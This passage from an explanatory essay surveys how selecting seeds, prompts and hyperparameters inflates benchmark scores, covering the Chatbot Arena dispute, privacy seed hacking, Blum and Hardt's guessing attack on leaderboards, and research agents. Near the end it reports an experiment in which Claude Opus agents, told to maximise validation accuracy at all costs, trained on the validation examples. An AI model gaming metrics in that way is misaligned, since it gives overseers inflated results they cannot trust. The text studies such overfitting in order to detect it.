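Each of the seven false gains rested on a single correct answer. Requiring two correct answers eliminated them in that comparison, but that result was lucky. Across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the stricter rule still gave a false rate of 5.8%. The team eventually combined eleven evaluations of the untrained model, for 1,408 attempts per problem, and ran a statistical test on each problem against that baseline. When they held out each of the eleven evaluations in turn and treated it as a trained model, the test found no false gains.

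Xu and colleagues also show that a language model may give different answers to the same problem even at temperature zero, where its output should be deterministic. They ran one model twice on 200 problems at that setting. When the server handled 64 requests at once, 16 answers changed between correct and incorrect, and four still changed when it handled requests one at a time. A team that uses a language model as its verifier should therefore score some candidates twice before assuming the scores have no noise.

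Changing the training seed reversed a comparison between two self-training methods. With majority voting, in which a model learns from the answers it gives most often, the model lost 0.55 previously solved problems for each one it gained on the first seed, but 1.53 and 1.33 on the next two. With a method that filters by the correct answer, it lost 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45. A team that ran only the first seed would have preferred majority voting. Xu and colleagues recommend running at least three.

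### The Chatbot Arena dispute

The most public argument about keeping the best score concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. Singh and colleagues objected that some providers could test many private variants and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Besides Meta's 27 variants, they found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. They also simulated the possible gain, but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

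In their reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators pointed out that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, so its result depended on that spread and not on voting. Their own simulation, with identical models and real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and they argued that the gain would fade as fresh votes arrived. They also noted that the two identical copies submitted by Singh and colleagues, which scored 17 points apart, had overlapping margins of error. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that a benchmark is meant to find the best variant.

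The luck model can be used to check the disputed sizes. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. If a model faces evenly matched opponents and there are no ties, its score after n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The highest score among 50 identical copies would then be about 14 points too high on average. Ties reduce the noise, so LMArena's 11 points is reasonable. The previous section's estimate for 27 copies was larger, at 22 points, because the copies that Singh and colleagues submitted had margins of error about twice as wide as this calculation gives for 3,000 votes.

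Luck alone could not plausibly add 50 or 100 points. Picking the best of 20 variants would gain 50 points only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, four times the voting noise. By the shrinkage formula, only about 3 of the 50 points would be luck. The other 47 would reflect answers that voters preferred, though voters can share a bias that fresh votes would not remove.

LMArena is also right that the luck fades, but how fast depends on whether the old votes stay in the average. If they do, an 11-point excess based on 3,000 votes falls only to 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes, and to about 1 point after 27,000. The operators promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, they would mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. More than half the luck could remain when they remove that mark. A score based only on fresh votes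 would exclude this luck from the start.

The luck model supports the operators' claims about the size of the effect and its eventual disappearance. It also supports Singh and colleagues' claims that a newly published score is too high on average when a provider picks the best of several variants, and that this affects the rankings, since a few points can move a model past several competitors. If Arena permanently published every score, as they demand, outsiders could also estimate the excess. The luck model doesn't show whether access was fair. LMArena maintains that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows.

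### When a guarantee depends on the seed

In differential privacy, choosing a seed can cause harm even if nobody reports an inflated score. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a result reveals little about any one person in the data. In its basic form, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Developers achieve this by adding random noise. When training a neural network, they usually limit how much each example can affect an update, then add noise determined by the seed.

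Privacy noise also makes results vary more between seeds, so developers can gain more by keeping only the best runs. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, trained an image classifier from scratch with 500 seeds. The gap between the best and worst accuracy was 3.6 points without privacy noise and 5.6 points with noise at ε = 4. They then simulated what they call seed hacking, using 500 fine-tuning runs of a pre-trained model on the same task. In each simulation, they drew ten runs, presented the best three as a new method, and compared them with three random runs of the same method as a baseline. A common rule of thumb accepts an improvement if the new method's average minus its standard deviation exceeds the baseline's average plus the baseline's standard deviation. The nonexistent improvement passed this test in 402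 of 1,000 simulations at ε = 0.5 and in 345 without privacy noise. It passed a paired t-test, a standard significance test, in 191 and 141 simulations respectively, compared with about 50 expected if seeds were chosen honestly.

Bao and Bindschaedler consider the argument that developers can choose the best seed because people will use only one model and don't care about the others that could have been trained. This is reasonable for an ordinary model if the chosen one really is better. The argument fails with differential privacy because the guarantee depends on the noise being random, and an attacker who knows how the developer chose the seed knows something about the noise.

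Choosing the seed that gives the most accurate result can greatly weaken a privacy guarantee. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with some disease after adding Laplace noise with an average size of 1/ε. A statistician tries ten seeds and publishes the result closest to the true count. The noise value closest to zero among the ten also has a Laplace distribution, but with a tenth of the average size, so the actual guarantee is 10ε. If the hospital advertises ε = 1, one patient's presence should change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7, but after the selection the limit is about 22,000.

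Publishing the seed is worse still, because anyone with the seed and the code can regenerate the hospital's noise and subtract it. Holohan (2023), in *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy*, therefore treats choosing and seeding the random number generator as part of building a private system. In other settings, a developer can rule out seed hacking by announcing the seeds in advance, but in differential privacy that announcement would break the privacy guarantee.

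## Choosing prompts and hyperparameters

A new seed usually just draws new plans from the same distribution. A new prompt or temperature changes the distribution itself, so part of its effect on the score persists in fresh runs. Roth measured both kinds of choice on the same collection of tabular datasets. Choosing the configuration with the best test score raised AUC by 0.040 on average. At 100,000 rows, the gain from choosing among ten seeds had almost disappeared, but part of the gain from choosing a configuration remained, which Roth attributes to real differences between the learning algorithms.

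*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone who reruns a configuration chosen for its score may well get a similar result. A prompt chosen this way can therefore pass for a real finding.

The number of possible prompts also has no natural limit. If an instruction has ten sentences and each could have four wordings, there are over a million versions, without counting added examples or new ideas. Seeds are interchangeable, so the number tried is enough to predict how the gain from luck will grow. The number of prompts tried is not enough, because twenty prompts might be near-identical rewordings or twenty different ways to plan. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how much similarity between variants matters when a provider tests variants of a model privately and submits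 the best. In their main example, 27 variants need the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated.

### What a higher score may mean

Suppose the robot developer adds a sentence to the prompt and the simulator score rises by four points. The plans may really be better. Telling a language model to think step by step is a well-known example of a real improvement. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) points out that such discoveries rarely came from theory, and that people instead tried prompts, watched what the model did, and refined them.

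The new sentence may instead suit the verifier, like the sample plan that taught the robot to cut behind people in chairs. When the verifier is a language model acting as a judge, its scores can depend on more arbitrary details, such as how its own instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the rankings that judges produced under five paraphrases of their instructions. For the correctness of answers on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, GPT-4o ranked first under some wordings and third under others, and a Qwen model ranged from first to fourth. For conversations on MT-Bench, the order never changed. A developer who tunes against a judge may therefore be fitting the exact wording of the judge's instructions on one task but not on another.

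A prompt can also contain information about the test cases. After watching the robot fail to find a broom, the developer might add to the prompt that brooms are usually in the hall cupboard, which is true in the test homes. The robot would still score higher in reruns on the same chores, but the advice would be useless in a house without a hall cupboard.

| Why the score rose | Gain remains with a new seed, same chores? | With new chores, same simulator? | With new chores and an independent check? |
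|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in the draws | No | No | No |
| Information about the test chores | Yes | No | No |
| Fit to the simulator's errors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Better plans | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column assumes that the independent check doesn't share the simulator's errors. One sentence can have several of these effects at once, so a partial drop on new chores is likely.

### Two innocuous prompts

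Silver ran a small experiment to show how little the final prompt reveals. The tasks were planning problems in PDDL, a formal language for describing the available actions, the starting state and the goal. Silver reworded a prompt until GPT-4.1 solved eight of ten tasks, then reworded it to lower the score until the model solved only three.

One of the two prompts tells the model it is an AI planner, asks it to think step by step and explain its reasoning, and gives an example of the output format. The other asks it to imagine narrating a story about an agent's actions as they unfold, and to summarise the plan at the end. Neither contains anything suspicious. The story prompt scored 80% and the planner prompt 30%, probably the reverse of what someone who knows the usual prompting advice would guess.

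Ten tasks are too few to show that the story prompt scored higher because of its wording. If two prompts chosen in advance were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time by Fisher's exact test. Silver deliberately looked for extremes, which makes a large gap more likely. If eleven prompts each had a 55% chance of solving any task, the best and worst would score about 50 percentage points apart on average.

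Silver argues that numerical settings such as the learning rate left limited room for this kind of tuning, and notes that researchers have norms for reporting searches over them. No such norm exists for rewording a prompt until it works.

### Forty prompts for each task

In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested many more prompts, on embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers. A search engine, for example, can then find passages whose numbers are close to a query's. Many of these models also take a short instruction. The public benchmark MTEB scores each model with one instruction per task, and developers may supply their own. The researchers had three language models write instructions for eleven tasks, removed near-duplicates to leave about 40 per task, and ran six embedding models with all of them.

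On a typical task, the standard deviation across prompts was 2–6% of a model's average score, but on some tasks it reached 30–45% for models from the BGE family. The same wording could help one model and hurt another. On an Amazon review classification task, the instruction that gave KaLM its best score (0.958, against 0.808 with its worst instruction) gave bge-base its worst score.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then let one model at a time use its best prompts, while the other five used either their default prompts or their worst ones. They repeated the ranking 1,000 times with resampled tasks and prompts, which gave these average ranks:

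| Model | All on default prompts | Own best prompts, others on default | Own best prompts, others on worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| e5-large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| bge-large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| bge-base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| bge-small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

The middle column shows what developers can do by choosing prompts for their own model, which is the more realistic case. The changes are modest. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen report that bge-large rose from fifth to third and overtook e5-large, but its average rank in the resampled rankings was still worse, at 3.9 against 3.1 for e5-large. The last column shows an upper bound, where someone who controls every model's prompts can put any of the six first or very close to it. This could happen in a paper whose authors write the prompts for their own system and all its rivals.

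Most of the models had MTEB scores above the median for the prompts in the study. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen interpret this as prompt hacking, which they define as reporting a single favourable prompt without breaking the benchmark's rules or changing the model. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) had already used the term, warning that researchers could easily "prompt hack" an experiment by trying prompts until they got the response they wanted and reporting only that. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) applied the idea to researchers who use language models to analyse data.

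A score above the median is weak evidence of selection, because developers who know their model well may write a better instruction at the first attempt than a language model would. Some default prompts also understated performance. The BGE models' reported scores on tweet sentiment, Amazon reviews and one similarity task fell in the lower tail of the range. Their default instruction, whatever the task, is to produce a representation for searching for relevant passages, which is poorly suited to classifying a tweet's sentiment. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that trying a few prompts written for the task could raise scores by as much as 10 percentage points, so a ban on changing the prompt would have made these models look worse than they are.

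The study also shows that information about a test can easily get into an ordinary-looking prompt. Some of the generated instructions named the benchmark, for example by requesting a similarity score for "SemEval STS 2014". One of the researchers read 100 of the prompts and accepted all of them, reasoning that the name might help the model identify the task. That is reasonable, but the name might also let a model recognise the test if its training data included the benchmark.

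### Close rankings and tuned winners

The choice of prompt affects rankings most when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares 15 language models under three prompts that range from generic to specific. Changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034, only 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. But some models moved up to seven places, mostly in the middle of the ranking, where many scores were close. The strong and weak groups stayed separate under all three prompts.

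Top places on public leaderboards are often just as close. *The Leaderboard Lottery* resampled the prompts in data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard to estimate how often the top-ranked model is really the best. Depending on the data, it was the best between 0% and 58% of the time, and between 8 and 35 models remained plausible winners. The resampled prompts appear to be the benchmark's questions, not developers' instructions, so this measures luck in the choice of questions. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that a model on the same leaderboard beats the one ranked just below it, and only three passed an ordinary significance test, before any correction for hidden variants. With margins this thin, a developer who tries a handful of prompts could easily change the order.

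Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open models and scored the shortlisted ones on separate mathematics and law questions. The top score exceeded their reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the search method. But the reference value gives nearly equal weight to every shortlisted prompt. A prompt that scores ten points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so much of the excess is the real advantage of using the best prompt.

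In the same experiment, the team estimated the effect of luck more fairly by choosing the best prompt on one part of the questions, scoring it on the rest, and averaging over repeated splits. The top scores were on average only 0.7 to 0.9 points above these held-out scores. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy in mathematics rose from 24.9% with the default prompt to 33.0% with the best one, and the held-out figure was 32.0%, so nearly all of the gain was real. For Mistral v0.3, the score appeared to rise from 16.9% to 17.4%, but the held-out figure was 16.3%. Differences that small could be noise.

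### Overfitting by choosing hyperparameters

Researchers studied the same problem with numerical hyperparameters long before anybody tuned prompts. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) examines the practice of picking the settings with the lowest estimated error. Because the estimate comes from a limited sample, a long search can find settings that fit random features of that sample.

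In one experiment, researchers generated 1,000 synthetic datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier's hyperparameters on each dataset, step by step, to reduce its cross-validation error. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the later steps were fitting chance patterns in the small datasets.

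Tuning more hyperparameters can produce a worse classifier. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of one classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version has a single scale for all the input features, while the flexible version has a separate scale for each. Setting those scales equal reproduces the simple version, so with perfect tuning the flexible version would never do worse. But it was significantly worse on most of the datasets and significantly better on only one. On the heart disease data, the flexible version had the better tuning score, so a developer relying on that score would have chosen it, even though its error on test data was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

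Cawley and Talbot also measured how much this selection makes reported results look better than they should. A common shortcut was to choose the hyperparameters once using all the data, then split the data into training and test sets and measure the error. This let the test examples influence the choice. A clean procedure chooses the hyperparameters again for each split, using only the training set. The shortcut gave a lower error than the clean procedure on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.2 percentage points, even though the classifier had only two hyperparameters.

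A bias of that size can make one method falsely appear better than others. Under the clean procedure, three classifiers showed no significant difference. When Cawley and Talbot evaluated one of them with another biased procedure, then in wide use, it scored significantly better than both of the others. Applying that procedure to all the classifiers doesn't necessarily fix the comparison, because it inflated one classifier's results significantly more than another's on 5 of the 13 datasets.

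### When one side gets more tuning

A comparison can also go wrong because one method's hyperparameters are searched more thoroughly than the other's. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* involving optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training. They first repeated a well-known experiment in which the simple optimiser SGD beat Adam, a more elaborate one, at training an image classifier. That experiment had tuned Adam's learning rate but left its other settings at their defaults. When Cooper and colleagues also tuned its epsilon setting, Adam did as well as SGD.

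Cooper and colleagues call this "hyperparameter deception" and stress that significance tests don't prevent it. More runs would have measured the gap between SGD and the poorly tuned Adam more precisely, but would not have shown that the choice of settings to search caused it.

The problem has continued with language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) examined claims that new optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. The paper attributes the inflated claims to unequal tuning and misleading evaluation set-ups. When every optimiser was carefully tuned, the best speedup over AdamW was 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

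The robot team could make the same mistake by tuning its own planner over twenty trials and comparing it with a rival's planner that the team ran once on default settings. Even if every gain from the twenty trials were real, the result would show only that a tuned planner beats an untuned one. To find out which method is better, the team would need to tune the rival's planner with a comparable search.

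### The case for tuning

Tuning is ordinary engineering, and a configuration that scores higher often works better. Leaving a household robot on the developer's first guess at its settings doesn't help the people who use it. Poor settings can also hide what a generator can do, as the BGE models' default prompt did.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) defend choosing hyperparameters by test score, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run, they drew 30 random configurations and compared the one that scored best on the test data with the one that scored best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test data raised the test score by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and by roughly 0.7 to 1.6 points on two smaller benchmarks. Nearly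 half of the CIFAR-10 runs showed no gain, almost always because both methods picked the same configuration.

The eight models kept the same order on three of the five benchmarks, and one neighbouring pair swapped places on each of the other two. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers can tune on the test set if they do so openly and treat all the models alike. However, their models were all neural networks tuned with the same kind of search, whereas Cawley and Talbot found unequal bias between classifiers whose hyperparameters were chosen in different ways.

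Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked at the quality of the chosen configuration instead of its reported score. They reanalysed tuning records from seven earlier studies to check whether each search had discarded a configuration that was truly better than its final choice. They excluded the roughly 38% of searches that never found a real improvement of at least 0.001. In around 60% of the remaining searches, the final choice was at least as good as every configuration that had led earlier in the search. In around 10%, it was worse than the configuration the search had started from.

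These results support tuning with a moderate number of trials and plenty of test data. They are less reassuring for the robot developer, who also has to worry about errors in the simulator, because these studies scored models against correct answers. Fregonara and colleagues also acknowledge that random search makes little use of a test set because, unlike in the robot developer's tuning, the result of one trial doesn't influence the next.

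## What a developer learns from watching the scores

The robot developer chose each trial based on earlier scores. The developer kept in the prompt the sentence about staying half a metre away from people because the score went up. If the score had fallen, the developer would have deleted the sentence and run different trials afterwards. Computer scientists study the effects of such choices in a field called adaptive data analysis. Their basic result is that much more selection may have been possible than the number of trials in a log suggests.

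### Configurations the developer could have reached

Suppose the developer gets only a yes-or-no answer about whether each trial beat the best score so far, and would always respond to the same answers in the same way. The possible histories then form a tree that starts at the first configuration. The first answer determines which of two configurations comes next, and each of those leads to two more. After k answers, the developer could have reached any of 2^k configurations, or 2^(kb) if each answer carries b bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers can therefore lead to about a million configurations, even though the log lists only twenty trials.

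A score usually carries more than one bit. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) counts the configurations that a developer could reach by reacting to scores. A test with n right-or-wrong items has n + 1 possible scores, and each sequence of earlier scores can lead to a different configuration, so trial k can run any of (n + 1)^(k − 1) configurations. With 1,000 chores that the robot either completes or fails, the twentieth trial could run any of about 10^57.

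The branches that nobody took matter because the test chores help to decide which branch the developer takes. If the chores happen to flatter one configuration, they also tend to steer the developer towards it. To be sure of the final score, the team therefore needs a test set that scores every configuration on the tree accurately. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the team draws n chores at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the M configurations on the tree then has a score that is off by more than

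√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

The table applies this to twenty trials on 1,000 chores, with δ at 5%.

| What the developer sees during tuning | Configurations on the tree | Limit on luck in any score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all twenty trials are over | 20 | 5.8 points |
| One yes-or-no answer per trial | about 1 million | 9.4 points |
| The exact number of chores completed | about 10^57 | 26 points |

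These limits hold for any developer, however perverse, and ordinary tuning should stay well below them.

Developers usually see more than a score. A list showing which of 100 chores failed can carry up to 100 bits, whereas the number of failures carries at most 6.7. Error messages can add more. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, put English at roughly one bit per character, so a 150-character message about a single failed chore carries about 150 bits. Much of this information is useful. Nobody could have found the bug that cut off long plans by looking at an average. But reading failures also led the developer to put the broom's location in the prompt. A developer can keep most of the benefit by reading failures on one set of chores and taking the reported score from another, as Jia and colleagues did with the 64 tasks they set aside.

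### Limits on luck when choices are adaptive

Russo and Zou's bound on luck, σ√(2I), also covers adaptive choice. Here σ is the noise in one score, and I is the information that the developer's choice contains about the noise. For the best of twenty equally good configurations on a fixed list, the bound is 2.4σ, or about 8.5 points for the robot planner. When a developer chooses adaptively, I can grow with each round. A yes-or-no answer adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, so a hundred rounds with one such answer each add at most 69 nats, and the bound rises to 11.8σ, or about 41 points.

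This bound is a worst case, which assumes that each answer is as likely to be yes as no and that all the information in the answers concerns noise. If only one trial in ten sets a new best, the answers carry less than half as much information, and the bound for a hundred rounds falls to 8.1σ.

Real differences between configurations lower the bound further. If a bug fix adds ten points, the developer will keep it regardless of the noise, so the choice depends very little on the noise. A choice can also be based on something unrelated to the noise in the score. In one of Russo and Zou's examples, a biologist picks the marker that varies most between samples and then reports its average. With normally distributed data this introduces no bias, because a sample's variance and average are independent. Similarly, choosing a prompt because it produces plans faster probably introduces little bias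 into its score.

### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

A hostile participant can get surprisingly close to the worst case. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how to climb a competition's leaderboard without learning anything about the task. The competition asks for a yes-or-no label for every item in a test set. The organiser keeps the correct labels secret and tells participants what fraction of each submission was right. The attacker never looks at the items, and proceeds as follows:

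1. Submit many lists of labels chosen by coin flips.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50% and discard the rest.
3. For each item, take the label that most of the kept lists give.
4. Submit the resulting list.

By luck, each kept list is slightly better than chance on the items that count towards the leaderboard. With 4,000 such items, a kept list gets about 50.6% of them right on average. Different lists make unrelated mistakes, so a majority vote adds up their small advantages. For k submissions and n items, the gain over chance is proportional to √(k/n) until it becomes large. Picking the best single list gains far less. These are approximate expected scores for 4,000 items:

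| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote of kept lists | Either one on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71% | 50% |

With a hundred submissions, the vote gains about 4.5 times the standard deviation of the noise in one score. If the attacker reversed the rejected lists instead of discarding them, the gain would be about 6.4 standard deviations, more than half of Russo and Zou's limit for a hundred yes-or-no answers.

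Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the leaderboard. The final submission's leaderboard score greatly overstated its accuracy, which was no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as the competition site Kaggle did, did not stop the attack. In theory, the attack still works when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of leaderboard labels, or 1.6 percentage points here.

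One common way of tuning a robot resembles the coin-flipping attack. Suppose the developer tries adding a hundred useless sentences to the prompt, one at a time, and keeps each one that raises the score slightly. Each sentence may consistently help with some chores and hurt with others, for no good reason. The developer will then tend to keep the sentences that suit the test chores, and their effects may add up. The final prompt could contain fifty extra sentences and score well without working any better in other homes.

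### Benchmarks that survived years of tuning

If ordinary research worked like this attack, popular benchmarks should have badly inflated scores by now. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for this inflation in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image classification benchmarks that researchers had tuned against for nearly a decade. They collected new test images, following the original procedures as closely as possible, and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

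The pattern across models is evidence against tuning as the cause of the drop. If tuning were the cause, later models should have lost the most, because they had more opportunity to adapt to the old images. Instead, each point that a model gained on the old ImageNet images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. The rankings hardly changed. The best ImageNet network lost 10.7 points, while an approach from before neural networks became standard lost 11.0.

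Random variation in the new sample could explain only about one point of the drop in accuracy, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. When they instead used the images that crowd workers had most consistently matched to their labels, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. They could not rule out that reuse of the original test had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

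Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced much of the extra difficulty to a form of the optimizer's curse in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). To match the new images to the old ones, Recht's team had asked about ten workers per image whether it showed the object named by its label, then chosen new images with similar approval rates. But a rate based on ten answers is noisy, and the candidates for the new test probably matched their labels less well overall than the images already in ImageNet. A high rate was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a candidate than for an ImageNet image.

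Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image and found average approval rates of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. Overfitting may account for some of that remainder, as may other differences between the two sets.

Kaggle provides cleaner evidence because it usually splits each competition's test set at random. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout, and the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In most of the 34 that used accuracy as the metric, the average gap was within 2 points in either direction, and public scores were not generally higher. The five with larger gaps all had either very little independent test data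 or a split that was not truly random.

The competition with the most submissions received 35,247, scored on a public set of about 249,000 items. Its public and private scores were almost identical. With the same number of submissions, the guessing attack would gain about 8 points on a yes-or-no test of that size.

The study did find traces of adaptive choice. In the four largest accuracy competitions, gaps too big to be chance were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as one would expect if watching the public score inflated it. But among the top submissions the effect was typically below one point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against this, and a robot team with a few hundred simulated chores would fall far short. Participants also could not see which public items they had got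 wrong, whereas the robot developer can watch every failed plan.

### Why ordinary tuning exploits so little

One likely reason is that people try models that resemble each other. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. When the choice of test images happens to raise one model's score, it tends to raise the scores of similar models too, so luck has less effect on which model scores best.

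Similarity also increases the number of models that a team can safely test. With 50,000 images, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 models on a fixed list if the team wants to be 95% sure that every score is within one point of the truth. Taking pairwise similarity into account raises this number about fourfold. It rises to 100 million if the team also assumes that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is not quite true.

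Even 100 million is not many for an adaptive search, since 27 rounds of yes-or-no answers create more than that many possible paths. Similarity between models can protect adaptive tuning only if it also holds on the paths the search didn't take. Mania and colleagues offer some evidence from an automated search that chose network designs adaptively. Twenty of its models, picked at random, agreed on 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images. But these models were about 97% accurate, and models that accurate would agree on about 94% of images even if their mistakes were unrelated.

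The other likely reason is the way people use scores. Blum and Hardt note that researchers who only check whether a new model is well above their previous best get little information from most trials. Their proposed leaderboard limits everyone to this check. If trials differ only by luck, new bests soon become rare, with an average of 3.6 in twenty trials and 5.2 in a hundred. A developer who changes course only after a new best therefore has few chances to adapt to noise. The guessing attack, by contrast, uses about half of all submissions.

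### Measuring the length of the recipe

Arora and Zhang measure the final recipe and ignore the path researchers took to it. They imagine an expert who knows everything that was known when the test set was created, and who then falls asleep like Rip van Winkle. A model's description length is the smallest number of bits that would allow this expert, on waking, to reproduce the result. At most 2^k recipes have k bits, and how the expert interprets each one does not depend on the test set. The reasoning about the tree therefore applies to the recipes, so with N test items, the true error exceeds the test error by at most a small constant times √(k/N).

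The expert would understand "train with momentum 0.9" because momentum is older than ImageNet. The recipe would have to spell out batch normalisation, which was invented later and may have become popular precisely because it did well on such tests. The recipe must also work for most random seeds, so a short recipe can't depend on a lucky one.

Arora and Zhang's recipe for ResNet-152, an image classifier, takes between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they count English text and whether the expert already knows an earlier network called AlexNet. ResNet-152's error on the ImageNet test was 4.49%, counting an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among its top five guesses. The upper bound on its true error is between 7.39% and 9.49%. The difference of three to five points is an upper limit on overfitting, so the actual amount could be smaller. A great advantage of this calculation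 is that it doesn't require a log of every model anybody tried.

The robot team would get much less from this method. If tuning determined forty words of the prompt, at ten bits per word, the recipe has 400 bits. The team would then need about 56,000 test chores to guarantee, by the formula for the tree, that luck contributes no more than 5 points, and with only 100 chores the formula guarantees nothing.

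### Research agents with very short summaries

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, based an experiment on the sleeping expert. They used AI agents because an agent, unlike a human researcher, can start afresh with no memory of earlier work. The Claude Opus agents worked on eight tasks, including census data, image classification and training a language model.

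An agent called the explorer trained one model after another and saw how each scored on a validation set. A second agent condensed the explorer's method into 64 or 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent, the reproducer, trained its own model using only this summary and the training data. The team kept a holdout set that no agent saw.

The explorers ran for up to several hundred rounds, yet their validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight tasks. The team checked the reproducers at 41 points where an explorer had set a new best. At 38 of them, the reproducer's validation score was at most 5% worse than the explorer's for both summary lengths. In one language-model run, the explorer had made about 30 non-default choices, and a 16-token summary preserved its performance while an 8-token one did not. With no summary, reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first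 attempt, so the summaries conveyed something the agents would not have done anyway.

This is good evidence that the explorers' gains did not come from memorising the validation set, but the mathematical guarantee covers only the reproducer's model. The guarantee is also loose. With a 32-token summary, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, it still allows the validation score to be about 20 points too high by chance.

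In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, these explorers' holdout scores matched or slightly exceeded those of explorers that saw numerical scores. Bertran and colleagues had set limits of 50 trials and seven new bests in advance. Only about 14 million sequences of answers can lead to a seventh new best within 50 trials, compared with about 560 trillion possible sequences of 49 unrestricted yes-or-no answers. With 5,000 validation items, this means that luck can shift the seventh model's score by at most 4.7 points, at 95% confidence. A tighter calculation for the five classification tasks gave limits between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the gaps between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points.

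In the third experiment, the team tried to make the agents overfit. They gave explorers the labelled validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy at all costs. On some tasks they also made the validation set much smaller (200 images in one case) or added wrong labels. The explorers began training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token summaries fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38, and at only 6 of the other 64.

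The contrast with the first experiment suggests that seeing individual cases is much more dangerous than seeing scores, though the team also changed the instructions and often the validation set. Training on the validation set is also a blatant form of overfitting, and milder forms may be harder to catch. A reproducer can't copy it without validation examples to train on, but it could copy the advice that brooms are in the hall cupboard, which would easily fit into 128 tokens and works as soon as it is in the prompt. The 5% tolerance could also hide a little luck, since 5% of the robot planner's score of 84 is about 4 points, as much as its last jump. Bertran and colleagues add that the language model may have seen some of the validation data in its own training, which would bypass the short summary.

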